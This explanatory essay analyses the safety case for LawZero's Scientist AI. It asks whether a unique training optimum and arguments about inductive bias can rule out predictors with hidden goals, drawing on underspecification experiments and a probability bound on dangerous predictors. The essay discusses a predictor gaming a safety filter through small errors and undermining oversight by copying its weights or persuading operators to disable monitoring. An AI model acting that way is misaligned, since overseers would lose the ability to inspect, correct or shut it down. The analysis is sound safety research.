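# Can inductive-bias arguments replace a unique optimum in the safety case for goal-free predictors?

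## What a goal-free predictor is, and the argument from a single best solution

A goal-free predictor is an AI system that takes a question about the world and returns a probability, without any preference about what happens after someone reads the answer. A user might ask whether a drug will help patients with a lung disease, or whether running a piece of code would open a security hole. The idea comes from older work on AI "oracles" that only answer questions. Such a predictor differs from the agents that the leading AI companies are building, which choose actions to reach goals.

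*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed one such system, called Scientist AI. LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, is trying to build it. LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2, 2026) announced a formal safety case for the design, meaning a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the full case.

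Part of the appeal of goal-free predictors is a short argument that the training objective has exactly one best solution, and that this solution is an honest predictor and so cannot have a hidden goal. We call this the uniqueness argument. Judging it requires a few ideas from machine learning and probability.

### Fitting data, and choosing between equal fits

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights at random (random initialization), so the network's initial answers are mostly arbitrary. They score those answers with a loss, a number that grows as the answers get worse. Gradient descent then calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes all the changes at once, and repeats the process many times. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of the data, so two runs on the same dataset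 end with different weights. Developers usually stop training because the loss is low enough or the budget has run out, and rarely because the loss could go no lower.

A low loss doesn't determine which solution a training method finds. For example, the line $y = x$ passes through the three data points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). So does the cubic $y = x + 4x(x-1)(x-2)$, because the extra term vanishes at 0, 1 and 2. Any loss that only measures misses at those points is zero for both curves, but at $x = 0.5$ the line is at 0.5 and the cubic is at 2. Inductive bias is whatever makes a training method settle on some solutions rather than others that fit equally well, so a method that returns the line has an inductive bias towards it. The three points can't explain that bias. The cause may be the form of the network, the starting weights or the size of the steps, and nobody has to have chosen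 it on purpose.

Bayesian statistics instead starts with a prior, which gives each candidate explanation a probability before the data come in. It multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood, the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data, then rescales the products to sum to one. The result is the posterior. The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues uses a prior that falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write an explanation down. Suppose the line and the cubic are the only candidates and the cubic takes three more bits. The prior then favours the line by $2^3 = 8$ to 1, and the data don't change that ratio because both curves predict the three points perfectly. Only the cubic rises above 1 at $x = 0.5$, so the posterior probability that the curve does so is 1/9, or about 11%. A method that settled on a single curve would give 0 or 1, depending on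 which it chose.

The 2025 paper counts this as a safety advantage. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one implies that an action is harmful, averaging over both keeps the warning, whereas ordinary training may by accident put all its weight on the other explanation. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero, add that the system would average two such theories and have no drive to run an experiment to settle which is right.

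The uniqueness argument relies on there being only one posterior once the prior is fixed, whereas infinitely many curves pass through three points. Training a network to match the posterior, instead of just to fit the data, therefore seems to remove the ambiguity. The training method still has an inductive bias, though, which is separate from the prior that the designers write down.

### The Scientist AI, as far as the argument needs it

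Call the predictor $Q$. Given a statement $y$ and a context $x$, it returns $Q(y \mid x)$, an estimate of the posterior probability

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

where $P_0$ is the prior and $D_n$ is a fixed dataset of $n$ records. Most text enters the dataset in the form "this source claimed this, on this date", which is true even if the claim is false, and the truth of the claim itself becomes one more thing to estimate. Bengio, in *Introducing LawZero*, describes the intended system as memoryless: its answer depends on the current question and on nothing that came before.

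A safety filter, which the authors call a guardrail, stands between the predictor and its users. The designers specify a harmful event $H$ in plain language. Before an answer goes out, the predictor estimates the probability of $H$ if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. The filter withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of $H$, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, by a threshold $\alpha$ or more. The filter takes consequences into account through an explicit rule that people can read and audit. But it relies on the predictor's own estimates, so if those are too low for harmful answers, the filter will let those answers through.

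The remaining requirement in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper is consequence-invariant training, which means that no part of training (the objective, the update rule, the choice of which saved version to keep) may reward or penalise a predictor for the effects of its deployed answers. This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. It also excludes the seemingly harmless practice of choosing among saved versions by how accurate their forecasts proved after release, because a version whose forecasts helped bring about the predicted events would score well. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* introduces the worry with a forecaster who also plays for Brazil in the World Cup. That person can improve the forecast by playing differently.

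The rule allows developers to train a predictor to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers. They may also add observed effects to a later predictor's dataset, as ordinary records for it to explain.

Consequence invariance also has a formal version. Swapping heads and tails on every fair coin tossed after training ends leaves the past unchanged, and the prior gives the swapped future the same probability as the original. Training is formally consequence-invariant if, for every such swap, the chance of moving from one predictor to another equals the chance of moving from the swapped version of the first to the swapped version of the second. An objective that rewarded heads would break this symmetry. The paper concedes that outsiders could hardly certify the property by watching a system's behaviour, and it leaves the exact relation between the informal and formal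 rules to future work. For now, consequence invariance is best read as a rule for engineers to follow.

A small difference in wording changes how much the rule is claimed to achieve. On LawZero's website, Bengio and colleagues write that the predictor "has no stake" in outcomes. In the same sentence of the manuscript dated July 14, 2026, they write that it "is given no stake". The manuscript's claim is about the training, so a reader can check it against the training code, but the website's claim is about the finished predictor and needs further support.

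### The uniqueness argument, step by step

**The objective is zero only at the posterior.** Requirement 3.34 of the 2026 paper is that the training objective $J$ be non-negative, with $J(P_n) = 0$ and $J(Q) > 0$ for every other $Q$. $Q$ matches the posterior if it gives the same probability on every question in a fixed family of questions of limited length. The paper stipulates this requirement, and whoever builds the system has to supply an objective that satisfies it.

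There are reasons to think that someone could train a network to match the Bayesian posterior. The 2025 paper points to GFlowNets, a method for training a network to produce explanations with probabilities proportional to a given score. When the score is prior times likelihood, the loss reaches exactly zero only if the network reproduces the posterior. The paper also notes that researchers have so far tried these methods only on narrow domains with short theories. In an interview about the project, Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that ordinary stochastic gradient descent can run on an objective "globally minimised by the Bayesian predictor".

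The prior and the data alone determine the posterior $P_n(y \mid x)$, so each question has one correct numerical answer, even if no one can compute it. Section 3.7.3 of the 2025 paper, "Unique solution to the training objective", explains that this matters because, if several answers were equally correct, a hidden process inside the system could choose among them without increasing the loss, and could use the choice to push events in some direction.

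That section also includes an exception. The conditional probability of $y$ given $x$ is the probability that both hold divided by the probability that $x$ holds. If $x$ has probability zero, this ratio is 0/0, and every answer satisfies the objective equally well. An example is the chance of rain tomorrow given that 2 + 2 = 5. The 2025 paper's remedy is to exclude contradictory questions.

Self-fulfilling predictions are another threat to uniqueness. Suppose that announcing a 90% chance of a bank failure would start a run that makes 90% correct, while announcing 2% would calm depositors and make 2% correct. The 2026 design handles this by training the predictor on questions of the form "how likely is the failure if the system releases the answer $q$?", which have a single answer for each value of $q$. The system still has to choose which self-consistent figure to release, but the code around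 the network makes that choice instead of the network itself, and it has to follow explicit, audited criteria.

The case for honesty is that the posterior $P_n$ has no reporting policy separate from its probabilities and no objective that those probabilities serve. It can be wrong because the data were thin or the prior was poor, but it can't be strategic. Proposition 5.3 formalizes part of this argument by applying the idea of swapped futures to a predictor's answers. A predictor is consequence-invariant if it gives the relabelled question the same answer as the original for every relabelling of the future that preserves the prior and leaves the past unchanged. $P_n$ meets this definition because the dataset lies in the past, so the relabelling doesn't change it, and relabelled events have the same prior probabilities as the originals. The numerator and denominator of the conditional probability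 therefore keep their values, and the answer stays the same.

The theorem is valid, but its reach is modest. As the authors point out, a predictor that always answers 0.5 is also invariant, so invariance doesn't imply accuracy. Invariance is also weaker than having no goals. In one of the paper's examples, a number drifts up or down along a line, and each released forecast influences the next step. An invariant predictor can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because the mirror image of that behaviour would be steering towards −5. But it could steer towards 0, which stays in place under the reflection. The neutrality is also only as good as the prior. If someone engineered the prior or the dataset so that the posterior itself led to harm, the proposition would still hold, and the authors place that case outside their scope.

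When the loss $J$ is zero, the predictor matches the posterior, so the prior and the data determine its answer to every question in the family. To serve a goal, it would have to move at least one answer away from the posterior, which would make $J$ greater than zero.

This argument is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to look inside the network. Even if the weights contained an inner optimizer, a part that searches for ways to achieve its own objective, the predictor's answers at zero loss would still match the posterior's on every question, tested or not. The predictor would have no other means of acting, since it has no memory and no output except these answers. Most worries about deceptive AI concern a system that behaves well under observation and differently elsewhere. Exact agreement rules out such a difference on the questions that the requirement covers.

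### The limit result and what it needs

Appendix A of the 2026 paper carries the argument from the ideal predictor to a trained one. Write $a_H(Q)$ for the amount by which deploying predictor $Q$ behind its filter raises the log-odds of the harm $H$, compared with a system that withholds every answer. The designers set a ceiling, $A_{\text{safe}}$. If $Q_t$ is the predictor after $t$ steps of training, the result is that

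$$\lim_{t \to \infty} a_H(Q_t) = a_H(P_n) \le A_{\text{safe}}.$$

With enough training, then, the deployed system becomes as safe as the posterior would be if deployed instead. The authors offer this argument as a fallback for readers who don't accept their main theorem, which bounds the danger at every step of training. The fallback argument rests on two premises.

One is convergence. Requirement 3.34 locates the minimum, but gradient descent may never get near it. The paper therefore assumes (4.13) that as training goes on, the share of deployment questions on which $Q_t$ misses the posterior by more than a shrinking margin goes to zero. Because this assumption only limits the share of questions, $Q_t$ may still answer some rare questions badly at any finite step, and a rare question can be the one that matters. The filter is also a yes-or-no rule, so where the posterior's risk estimate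 is right at $\alpha$, even a tiny error can flip the decision.

The other premise is that the posterior recognises the hazard, $a_H(P_n) \le A_{\text{safe}}$. The filter doesn't guarantee this, because it checks each answer separately. With a threshold of 0.01, a thousand released answers could each raise the log-odds of harm by just under 0.01. If those increases add up, the total is almost 10, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 22,000 and turns a one-in-a-million risk into roughly 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the inequality as a separate condition, which someone has to check or assume for each harm and each way of deploying the system.

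Another limitation is that the probabilities in $a_H$, which the result uses to measure harm, come from the posterior. If the dataset contains too little about some danger, the inequality can hold by a wide margin even when the real risk is high. The authors acknowledge that their guarantee is relative to $P_n$ and not to the truth.

Neither premise involves consequence-invariant training. If training reaches the posterior, the path it took doesn't matter, and a predictor that had picked up a goal along the way could no longer act on it. Consequence-invariant training is needed only if training doesn't reach the posterior.

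A trained predictor will always fall short of the single best solution. The 2025 paper says that compute will always be finite, "leaving room for unexpected behavior", and proposes confidence intervals and filters to contain that behavior. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that neural networks will always make mistakes. A critic on the LessWrong page *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that any mismatch between the system's model of the world and the world itself could give rise to the equivalent of persistent goals. This inference may be too hasty, since most mismatches are presumably just errors, but the uniqueness argument provides no way to answer it.

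Fornasiere and colleagues describe training as starting with a random network, which is too incoherent to have goals, and moving towards an idealised scientist, which also has none. They consider both harmless and locate the difficulty in the predictors between them. Every deployed predictor will be one of these, with a loss somewhat above the minimum. We can't infer from the uniqueness of the minimum which predictor at that loss training will produce, or whether it will be dangerous.

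## Why near-optimal predictors can still differ where it matters

Excess loss is how much worse a predictor scores on the training objective than the best possible predictor. Every trained predictor has some, because training stops short of the minimum. The best possible predictor is the posterior, which scores zero, so the excess loss of a predictor $Q$ is $J(Q)$. Only one set of answers has zero excess loss, but a great many have an excess loss of 0.001.

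### From one best solution to many good ones

Suppose that there are only two questions, that the posterior probability is 0.5 on both, and that they count equally. Near 0.5, the usual logarithmic loss on a question is about twice the squared error, so the average loss for the answers $q_1$ and $q_2$ is roughly

$$(q_1 - 0.5)^2 + (q_2 - 0.5)^2.$$

This is zero only at the point (0.5, 0.5), but it equals 0.01 everywhere on a circle of radius 0.1 around that point. Two predictors on the circle can have the same score even though one answers 0.6 to the first question, overstating the risk, and the other answers 0.4, understating it. With a million questions, the circle becomes a sphere whose surface has 999,999 dimensions. Further training shrinks the sphere, but its surface still has the same number of dimensions.

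Predictors can also score about equally well in training but answer differently elsewhere, a problem called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) introduces it with a simulated epidemic. The model has two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and this rate is all that can be estimated from the case counts. A disease with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ looks the same at first as one with $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$, since both grow at 0.2 per day. But the model's equations imply that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 4.5% at the peak of the second.

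When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data by gradient descent, the starting value of $D$ determined which forecast they got. Some forecasts fitted the data equally well but had peaks orders of magnitude apart. The data were simulated from the same model, so these differences didn't come from fitting the wrong one.

The Scientist AI objective is meant to avoid this by covering every question in the family, including questions about the future. However, it covers them through an average. Bengio and colleagues write the objective as

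$$J(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\big[J_{(x,y)}(Q)\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the distribution from which training draws its questions and $J_{(x,y)}$ is the loss on one question. For the minimum to be unique, every question needs some positive weight under $\pi$, but that weight can be as small as you like. Most weights will have to be extremely small. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about $10^{470}$ strings of 100 fragments, and even if only a tiny share of them are valid questions, no training run could sample more than a sliver of that share. The network's answers to the rest depend on how it generalises from the questions it did see, and so on its inductive bias.

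If a question has weight $w$ and the predictor's average excess loss is $\varepsilon$, its excess loss on that question can be as high as $\varepsilon / w$. A low average therefore rules out a bad answer only when $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $w$ times the excess loss from that answer.

Another gap is that a finite network may be unable to represent the posterior. Bengio and colleagues leave the size of the resulting error to future work. Their requirement gives a unique minimum among all possible sets of answers. It doesn't give one among the much smaller collection of answers that a particular network can produce. Suppose that the posterior is 0.9 on two equally weighted questions, and that a network has the capacity to learn either one but will then answer 0.5 to the other. This network has two best solutions, and the objective is indifferent between them. If only one of the questions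 matters for safety, one solution gets it right and the other doesn't. (A limited network may also score best with some rule that is simpler than the posterior, which bears on whether simplicity favours honest prediction.)

The loss that developers compute is also only an approximation of $J$, because computing $J$ exactly would require the posterior they are trying to find. The 2026 design relies on an Explainer, a trained model that proposes unobserved statements that might explain the data. The predictor gives each statement a probability, and the system averages over a small sample of statements because it can't average over all of them. A sample that misses an important explanation can move the minimum of the computed loss. For example, suppose one explanation has a posterior probability of 0.4 and makes a harm certain, and the harm otherwise has a 1-in-6 chance. The posterior probability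 of harm is then $0.4 + 0.6/6 = 0.5$. If the training samples never included that explanation, the computed loss could be lowest at about 0.17, and more training would then move the predictor closer to that wrong answer.

Finally, uniqueness concerns a predictor's answers and leaves its weights undetermined, since many settings of the weights give the same answers.

### What a wrong answer to a rare question costs

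Suppose that the honest probability of harm is 0.5 and the predictor says 0.01. Bengio and colleagues don't fix the form of the loss on a single question, so the calculations here use the logarithmic loss, measured in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The excess loss on this question is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 1.61 \text{ nats}.$$

This is a large error on one question. But if such questions carry one millionth of the training weight and the predictor makes the same error on all of them, its average loss rises by only 0.0000016 nats.

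Developers would have trouble detecting a difference that small. They estimate the average loss from a sample of test questions, and the estimate has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the loss across questions and $n$ is the number of questions. If $s$ is 1 nat, a million test questions give a standard error of 0.001 nats, about 600 times the difference. Reducing the standard error to the size of the difference would take about 380 billion questions.

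Scoring two predictors on the same questions helps, because much of the noise then cancels. But a random sample of a million questions contains one question of the rare kind on average, and has a 37% chance of containing none. Developers who already know which kind of question to worry about can test it directly, but they can't identify that kind from the average loss.

### Guaranteed weight for safety questions

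Requirement 5.17 of the 2026 paper addresses this problem. For a given harm $H$, the safety filter's questions about $H$ must together receive at least a fixed share $\tau_s$ of the training weight, a condition that Bengio and colleagues call safety-query coverage. They also require equal weights for questions that differ only by a relabelling of the future that the prior can't distinguish, so that the choice of training questions doesn't itself favour some outcomes.

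If $\tau_s$ is 1 in 100 and the predictor makes the error above on every safety question, its average loss rises by 0.016 nats. This is 10,000 times the earlier figure and 16 times the standard error from a million test questions. Developers would notice the increase, and the gradient signal to correct the error would be much stronger. The remedy also leaves 99% of the training weight for everything else.

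The guarantee applies to the safety questions as a whole, though, not to each one. If the predictor makes the error on only one safety question in 10,000, weighted by frequency in training, the affected questions make up $\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000}$, or one millionth, of the total training weight. The average loss then rises by 0.0000016 nats, the same as without the remedy. For example, the predictor could underestimate the risk of one unusual kind of attack and assess every other risk correctly.

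Rare harms cause a further difficulty because underestimating a small probability adds little to the loss, even on the question itself. Suppose that releasing an answer would raise the probability of a catastrophe from one in a million to one in ten thousand. An honest predictor would report a rise of about 4.6 in the log-odds, far above a filter threshold of, say, 0.01. A predictor that answers "one in a million" in both cases would report no rise, so the filter would release the answer. The excess loss on the question about release is only about 0.00036 nats. If the predictor made this error every time the filter asked about a release, and those questions were half of all safety questions, its average loss would rise by about 0.0000018 nats. Even with the guaranteed weight in place, being wrong by a factor of 100 on every release would raise the average loss about as little as the error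 in the original example.

A loss based on squared differences in log-odds would help here, because it would penalise that error heavily. But using it requires a good estimate of the honest log-odds, and the data contain few examples of rare catastrophes to estimate them from.

The remedy also depends on someone identifying the safety questions. Under the requirement, these must include every question whose released answer could change the probability of $H$. Working out which answers could do that is a hard forecasting problem, and a list made for one harm may miss the questions that matter for another. Giving a question extra weight also can't correct a badly computed loss or supply a label for a fact that nobody observes.

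Bengio and colleagues use coverage to ensure that disagreement with the posterior on safety questions adds to the loss. They don't claim that coverage alone makes a predictor safe, and they argue separately that few of the predictors at a given loss have errors that combine to cause harm. In an appendix, they acknowledge that this second argument weakens if harmful errors lie in directions along which the loss hardly changes. The calculations above suggest that this is a realistic possibility for rare harms.

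### Evidence from repeated training runs

Experiments on ordinary networks show that underspecification happens in practice. Researchers usually train the same network several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They first check that the copies score about equally on ordinary test data, then stress-test them on unusual inputs chosen to reveal how they generalise. If the training data simply led the network to a wrong rule, all the copies should fail in the same way. Large differences between copies suggest instead that the data did not determine which rule the network would learn.

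D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose more than 20-fold, to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs had no clear relation to its score on corrupted ones, so choosing the copy with the best ordinary score wouldn't reliably have given the most robust one.

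The problem remained when training started from a larger network that had already learned from many more images. Thirty fine-tuned copies (trained further on a narrower task) averaged 86.2% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.09 percentage points. On photographs with altered contrast, the standard deviation was 1.9 points.

Another of their cases is closer to a system that returns probabilities. They fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and compared the calibration of two of them, meaning how well predicted probabilities matched observed frequencies. The two were almost identical on the four types of camera in the training data, but differed markedly on a fifth, new type. A developer who tested only on the first four types would have had no reason to prefer either network.

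For language, the same researchers trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, and fine-tuned each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then measured how much more similar each model rated "a woman is walking" than "a man is walking" to sentences such as "a doctor is walking", and compared the results with the share of women in each profession in US employment statistics. The correlation was about 0.3 for some models and 0.7 for others. So some models relied on gender stereotypes much more than others, although the task didn't require it.

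The widest spread comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All the runs started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the starting weights of a small added classifier and the order of the examples. On the standard test, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They also tested the models on pairs of sentences that swap subject and object. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, while guessing would give 50%.

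Some of this kind of variation is noise from using a limited number of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separated this noise from real differences between runs by fine-tuning each of two sizes of BERT 1,000 times. For the smaller model, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimated real difference was only 0.21 points. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation was real. Noise on this scale can't explain a range from 0% to 66.2%.

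A later finding suggests that longer training might not have made the models behave alike. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues examined the same 100 models and found that those that handled word order fairly well were in a different basin of the loss landscape from those that relied on shared words. Moving between the basins means passing through weights with a higher loss. Gradient descent tends to avoid such increases, so a model that has settled in one basin will probably stay there.

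These experiments are from 2019 and 2020 or build on models from then, and the networks were small by current standards (the largest BERT had 340 million weights). They show that models with equal scores can behave very differently, but the size of the differences may not be the same in current systems or in a Scientist AI.

Another difference is that the stress tests used inputs that the training data hardly covered, whereas the Scientist AI objective gives some weight to every question in its family. Unlimited training would therefore eventually correct every answer, but when training is limited, giving a question one millionth of the weight is almost the same as leaving it out.

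The experiments also found differences in errors, but these are not evidence of hidden goals. A dangerous predictor would have to make many errors that all allow the same harm. The errors that McCoy and colleagues found followed a pattern. A model that treats shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from another will get a whole class of questions wrong in the same direction, because one shortcut produces all of those answers. Errors can therefore be systematic without the network having a goal, although being systematic in a way that causes a specific harm is a much stronger condition.

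The 100 models did behave fairly consistently on five of the six main categories of sentence pairs in McCoy and colleagues' stress test. In an earlier experiment, McCoy and other colleagues trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on data that fitted two different rules equally well. Some types learned the same rule in every run, while copies of other types split between the two. Since the data were equally ambiguous for all six types, the consistency must have come from the inductive bias of the network and its training. McCoy and colleagues suggest that reducing the variation between runs may require models with stronger inductive biases.

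## What a claim about training tendencies must state

When many predictors score almost equally well, a safety case must include a claim about which of them training will produce. The simplest claim, that gradient descent tends to find honest predictors, can't be judged because it doesn't specify how often this happens, which predictors count as honest, or which networks and amounts of training it covers.

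The people behind Scientist AI have made the claim in several strengths. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (ELK is the problem of eliciting what a model knows), Bengio argued that goal-directed predictors take up an exponentially small volume of the space of predictors, so training is unlikely to hit one by accident. LawZero writes in its introduction to the design that training "does not produce a schemer", which allows no exceptions, but in the next paragraph mentions a result that bounds the probability of a dangerous predictor. Its press release calls that probability "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. The mathematical result behind these statements, Theorem 5.26 of the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, only bounds a probability.

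### "Usually" and "with probability below"

Repeated training can show that something usually happens. Suppose a developer trains 100 predictors, the same number of copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues trained, and reliable tests find no dangerous one. The true rate of dangerous predictors is then probably below about 3%, because at that rate only about 5% of such batches would contain none. Showing in the same way that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs.

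Large models cost too much to train even a hundred times, and most people would find a 3% chance of a predictor that helps cause a catastrophe far too high. A claim about very small probabilities therefore has to rest on an argument about how training works, and experiments can test the premises of that argument.

### Which predictors count as dangerous

The claim must describe the predictors to be avoided without assuming the answer. "Predictors with a hidden goal" is a poor description because nobody can reliably tell from a network's weights or a sample of its answers whether it has one. "Predictors that differ from the posterior" is no better, because it covers every trained predictor, and many of the differences are harmless. For example, a predictor that always answers 0.5 is badly wrong, but its answers wouldn't help someone build a weapon.

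Bengio and colleagues define danger by its effect on the chosen harm $H$. In one of the paper's examples, $H$ is that the deployed system has reduced people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, perhaps by copying its weights to an outside server or by persuading operators to switch off monitoring. A predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind its filter raises the log-odds of $H$ by more than the designers' ceiling:

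$$a_H(Q) > A_{\text{safe}}.$$

This definition doesn't mention goals, so it applies whether the harm comes from an inner optimizer or from an unlucky pattern of errors. It also doesn't specify how many such predictors there are.

The choice of $H$ can still build in the conclusion in another way. The argument covers only harms that a single mistaken answer is unlikely to cause, and this limit is part of the case for expecting dangerous predictors to be rare. The limit is legitimate, but someone then has to show that each harm of interest falls within it. Ending human oversight might take hundreds of misleading answers, or just one wrong answer about whether a piece of code is safe to run.

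Lowering the ceiling $A_{\text{safe}}$ makes the standard stricter, but more predictors then count as dangerous, so the chance of getting a dangerous one stays the same or rises.

The chance of a dangerous predictor differs from the chance of harm. Suppose $H$ has probability 1 in 10,000 if the system withholds everything, and $A_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.7, which roughly doubles the odds. With a predictor that meets the standard, the probability of harm is then at most about 2 in 10,000. If the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most 1 in 1,000, and such a predictor makes harm certain, the total probability of harm is at most about 12 in 10,000, with dangerous predictors contributing up to 10 of the 12.

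### Rare compared with what

"Exponentially small volume" has no definite meaning without a specified way to measure volume. Suppose a harm requires the predictor to answer below 0.01 on ten particular questions. If the answers were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, each would have a 1% chance of being that low, and the chance that all ten were would be $10^{-20}$. But a network typically calculates log-odds and then converts them to a probability. If the log-odds were independent and spread evenly between −10 and 10, each answer would have about a 27% chance of being below 0.01, and the chance that all ten were would be about two in a million. Both ways of measuring volume are reasonable, but their results differ by a factor of about 200 trillion.

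Bengio and colleagues measure rarity against the initialization distribution $\mu$, the distribution of predictors produced by drawing a network's weights at random before training. It is separate from the Bayesian prior $P_0$. The choice is natural because training starts from this distribution, so any difference between it and the trained predictors results from training. However, the claim then applies only to one type of network and one way of drawing the weights, and a developer who changes either has to estimate the rarity again.

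A claim about training tendencies must compare predictors with about the same loss. Showing that dangerous networks are rare among all random networks isn't enough. Suppose one random network in $10^{100}$ has a low loss, and half of those networks are dangerous. Dangerous low-loss networks are then extremely rare at initialization, but a training method that was equally likely to return any low-loss network would return a dangerous one half the time.

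### Loss bands and the two numbers

The paper therefore divides the range of possible losses into intervals of equal width $\Delta$. Predictors whose loss lies in the same interval form a loss band, $B$. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of dangerous predictors and $\nu_t$ the distribution of predictors, across random seeds, after $t$ steps of training. Before training, $\nu_0 = \mu$.

The dangerous fraction is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at initialization:

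$$R_{\text{shell}} = \sup_B \nu_0(\mathcal{A} \mid B).$$

(The symbol sup means the maximum, or the limit of the values if they never quite reach one. It runs over the bands in which random networks have some chance of landing.)

The enrichment factor $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how far training can raise that share. At every step, and in every band that training reaches, it has to satisfy

$$\nu_t(\mathcal{A} \mid B) \le C_{\text{bad}}\, \nu_0(\mathcal{A} \mid B).$$

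Suppose one in a million predictors in some band is dangerous at initialization, and one in 10,000 of the trained predictors in the same band is dangerous. Training has then multiplied the dangerous share by 100, so $C_{\text{bad}}$ must be at least 100. Training may strongly favour some predictors in a band without raising $C_{\text{bad}}$, provided the ones it favours are no more often dangerous than the rest.

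The paper adds the technical condition that training never produces predictors that could not have appeared at initialization. Drawing the starting weights from a normal distribution helps to meet this condition, because any setting of the weights is then possible. Some common methods instead draw them from a bounded interval, and training can move the weights outside it.

### The bound and its proof

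Theorem 5.26 is that, at every training step $t$,

$$\nu_t(\mathcal{A}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

The proof is short. Every trained predictor lies in exactly one band, so the probability of a dangerous predictor is an average of the shares in the bands, weighted by how often training lands in each:

$$\nu_t(\mathcal{A}) = \sum_B \nu_t(B)\, \nu_t(\mathcal{A} \mid B).$$

Each share on the right is at most $C_{\text{bad}}$ times the initial share in that band, and no initial share is larger than $R_{\text{shell}}$. Every term in the average is therefore at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$, and so is the average.

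If the dangerous fraction is $10^{-20}$ and training multiplies it by at most $10^6$, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most $10^{-14}$, which is negligible. If training can multiply it by $10^{18}$, the bound is one in a hundred. So a dangerous fraction of $10^{-20}$ isn't enough by itself to show that the risk is negligible.

The bound can also be much too pessimistic, because the largest share and the largest multiplication may occur in different bands. For example, suppose a high-loss band starts with a dangerous share of $10^{-9}$, which training doubles, and a low-loss band starts with a share of $10^{-12}$, which training multiplies by 1,000. The true probability is at most $2 \times 10^{-9}$, but the theorem multiplies $10^{-9}$ by 1,000 and gives $10^{-6}$. An appendix to the paper avoids this by working band by band.

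### Why the size of the enrichment factor carries the burden

Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as "algebraic" once the reader grants the premise about enrichment. As written, that premise only requires $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be finite, and if there are finitely many bands, a finite value always exists because no share can exceed 1. If the smallest non-zero dangerous share in any band at initialization is $10^{-20}$, then $C_{\text{bad}} = 10^{20}$ satisfies the inequality no matter what training does, because the right-hand side is at least 1 in every band that starts with any dangerous predictors. In the other bands, the technical condition keeps the share at zero.

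Finitely many bands are enough if the loss has a maximum. Logarithmic loss has one here because the paper gives the predictor's answers a fixed number of binary digits, which keeps them away from 0 and 1.

With $C_{\text{bad}} = 10^{20}$, though, the theorem is useless. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is at least $10^{-20}$, so the upper bound on the probability is at least 1 and rules nothing out. The theorem would hold even if the training method always returned a dangerous predictor.

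To be informative, $C_{\text{bad}}$ must be far below $1/R_{\text{shell}}$. The evidence for this can't come from counting dangerous predictors among the trained ones, because anyone who could count them accurately enough would already know $\nu_t(\mathcal{A})$ and wouldn't need the theorem. Splitting the probability into two factors helps only if there is a separate argument for each. The proposed reason for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm requires many errors to line up, and the proposed reason for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that consequence-invariant training gives no signal that points towards such errors.

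They acknowledge that neither number is directly computable in practice. They use made-up figures to illustrate how rare dangerous predictors might be, but they don't estimate $C_{\text{bad}}$ for any design. LawZero calls the probability "extremely small" on the basis of the two arguments, and nobody has yet calculated it.

### A population that nobody can sample

A developer would want to deploy a predictor from one of the lowest loss bands, but random networks almost never have a loss that low. As a rough illustration, if a low loss required 1,000 independent answers to be close to the posterior, and a random network got each one close enough with probability 1/10, only one network in $10^{1000}$ would qualify. A real network's answers are correlated, so the true fraction may be much larger, but drawing random networks until enough of them have a low loss is presumably still infeasible.

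$R_{\text{shell}}$ nevertheless takes account of the share of exactly these networks that is dangerous. That share is a well-defined ratio of two tiny probabilities, but no one can find it by sampling networks and counting the dangerous ones.

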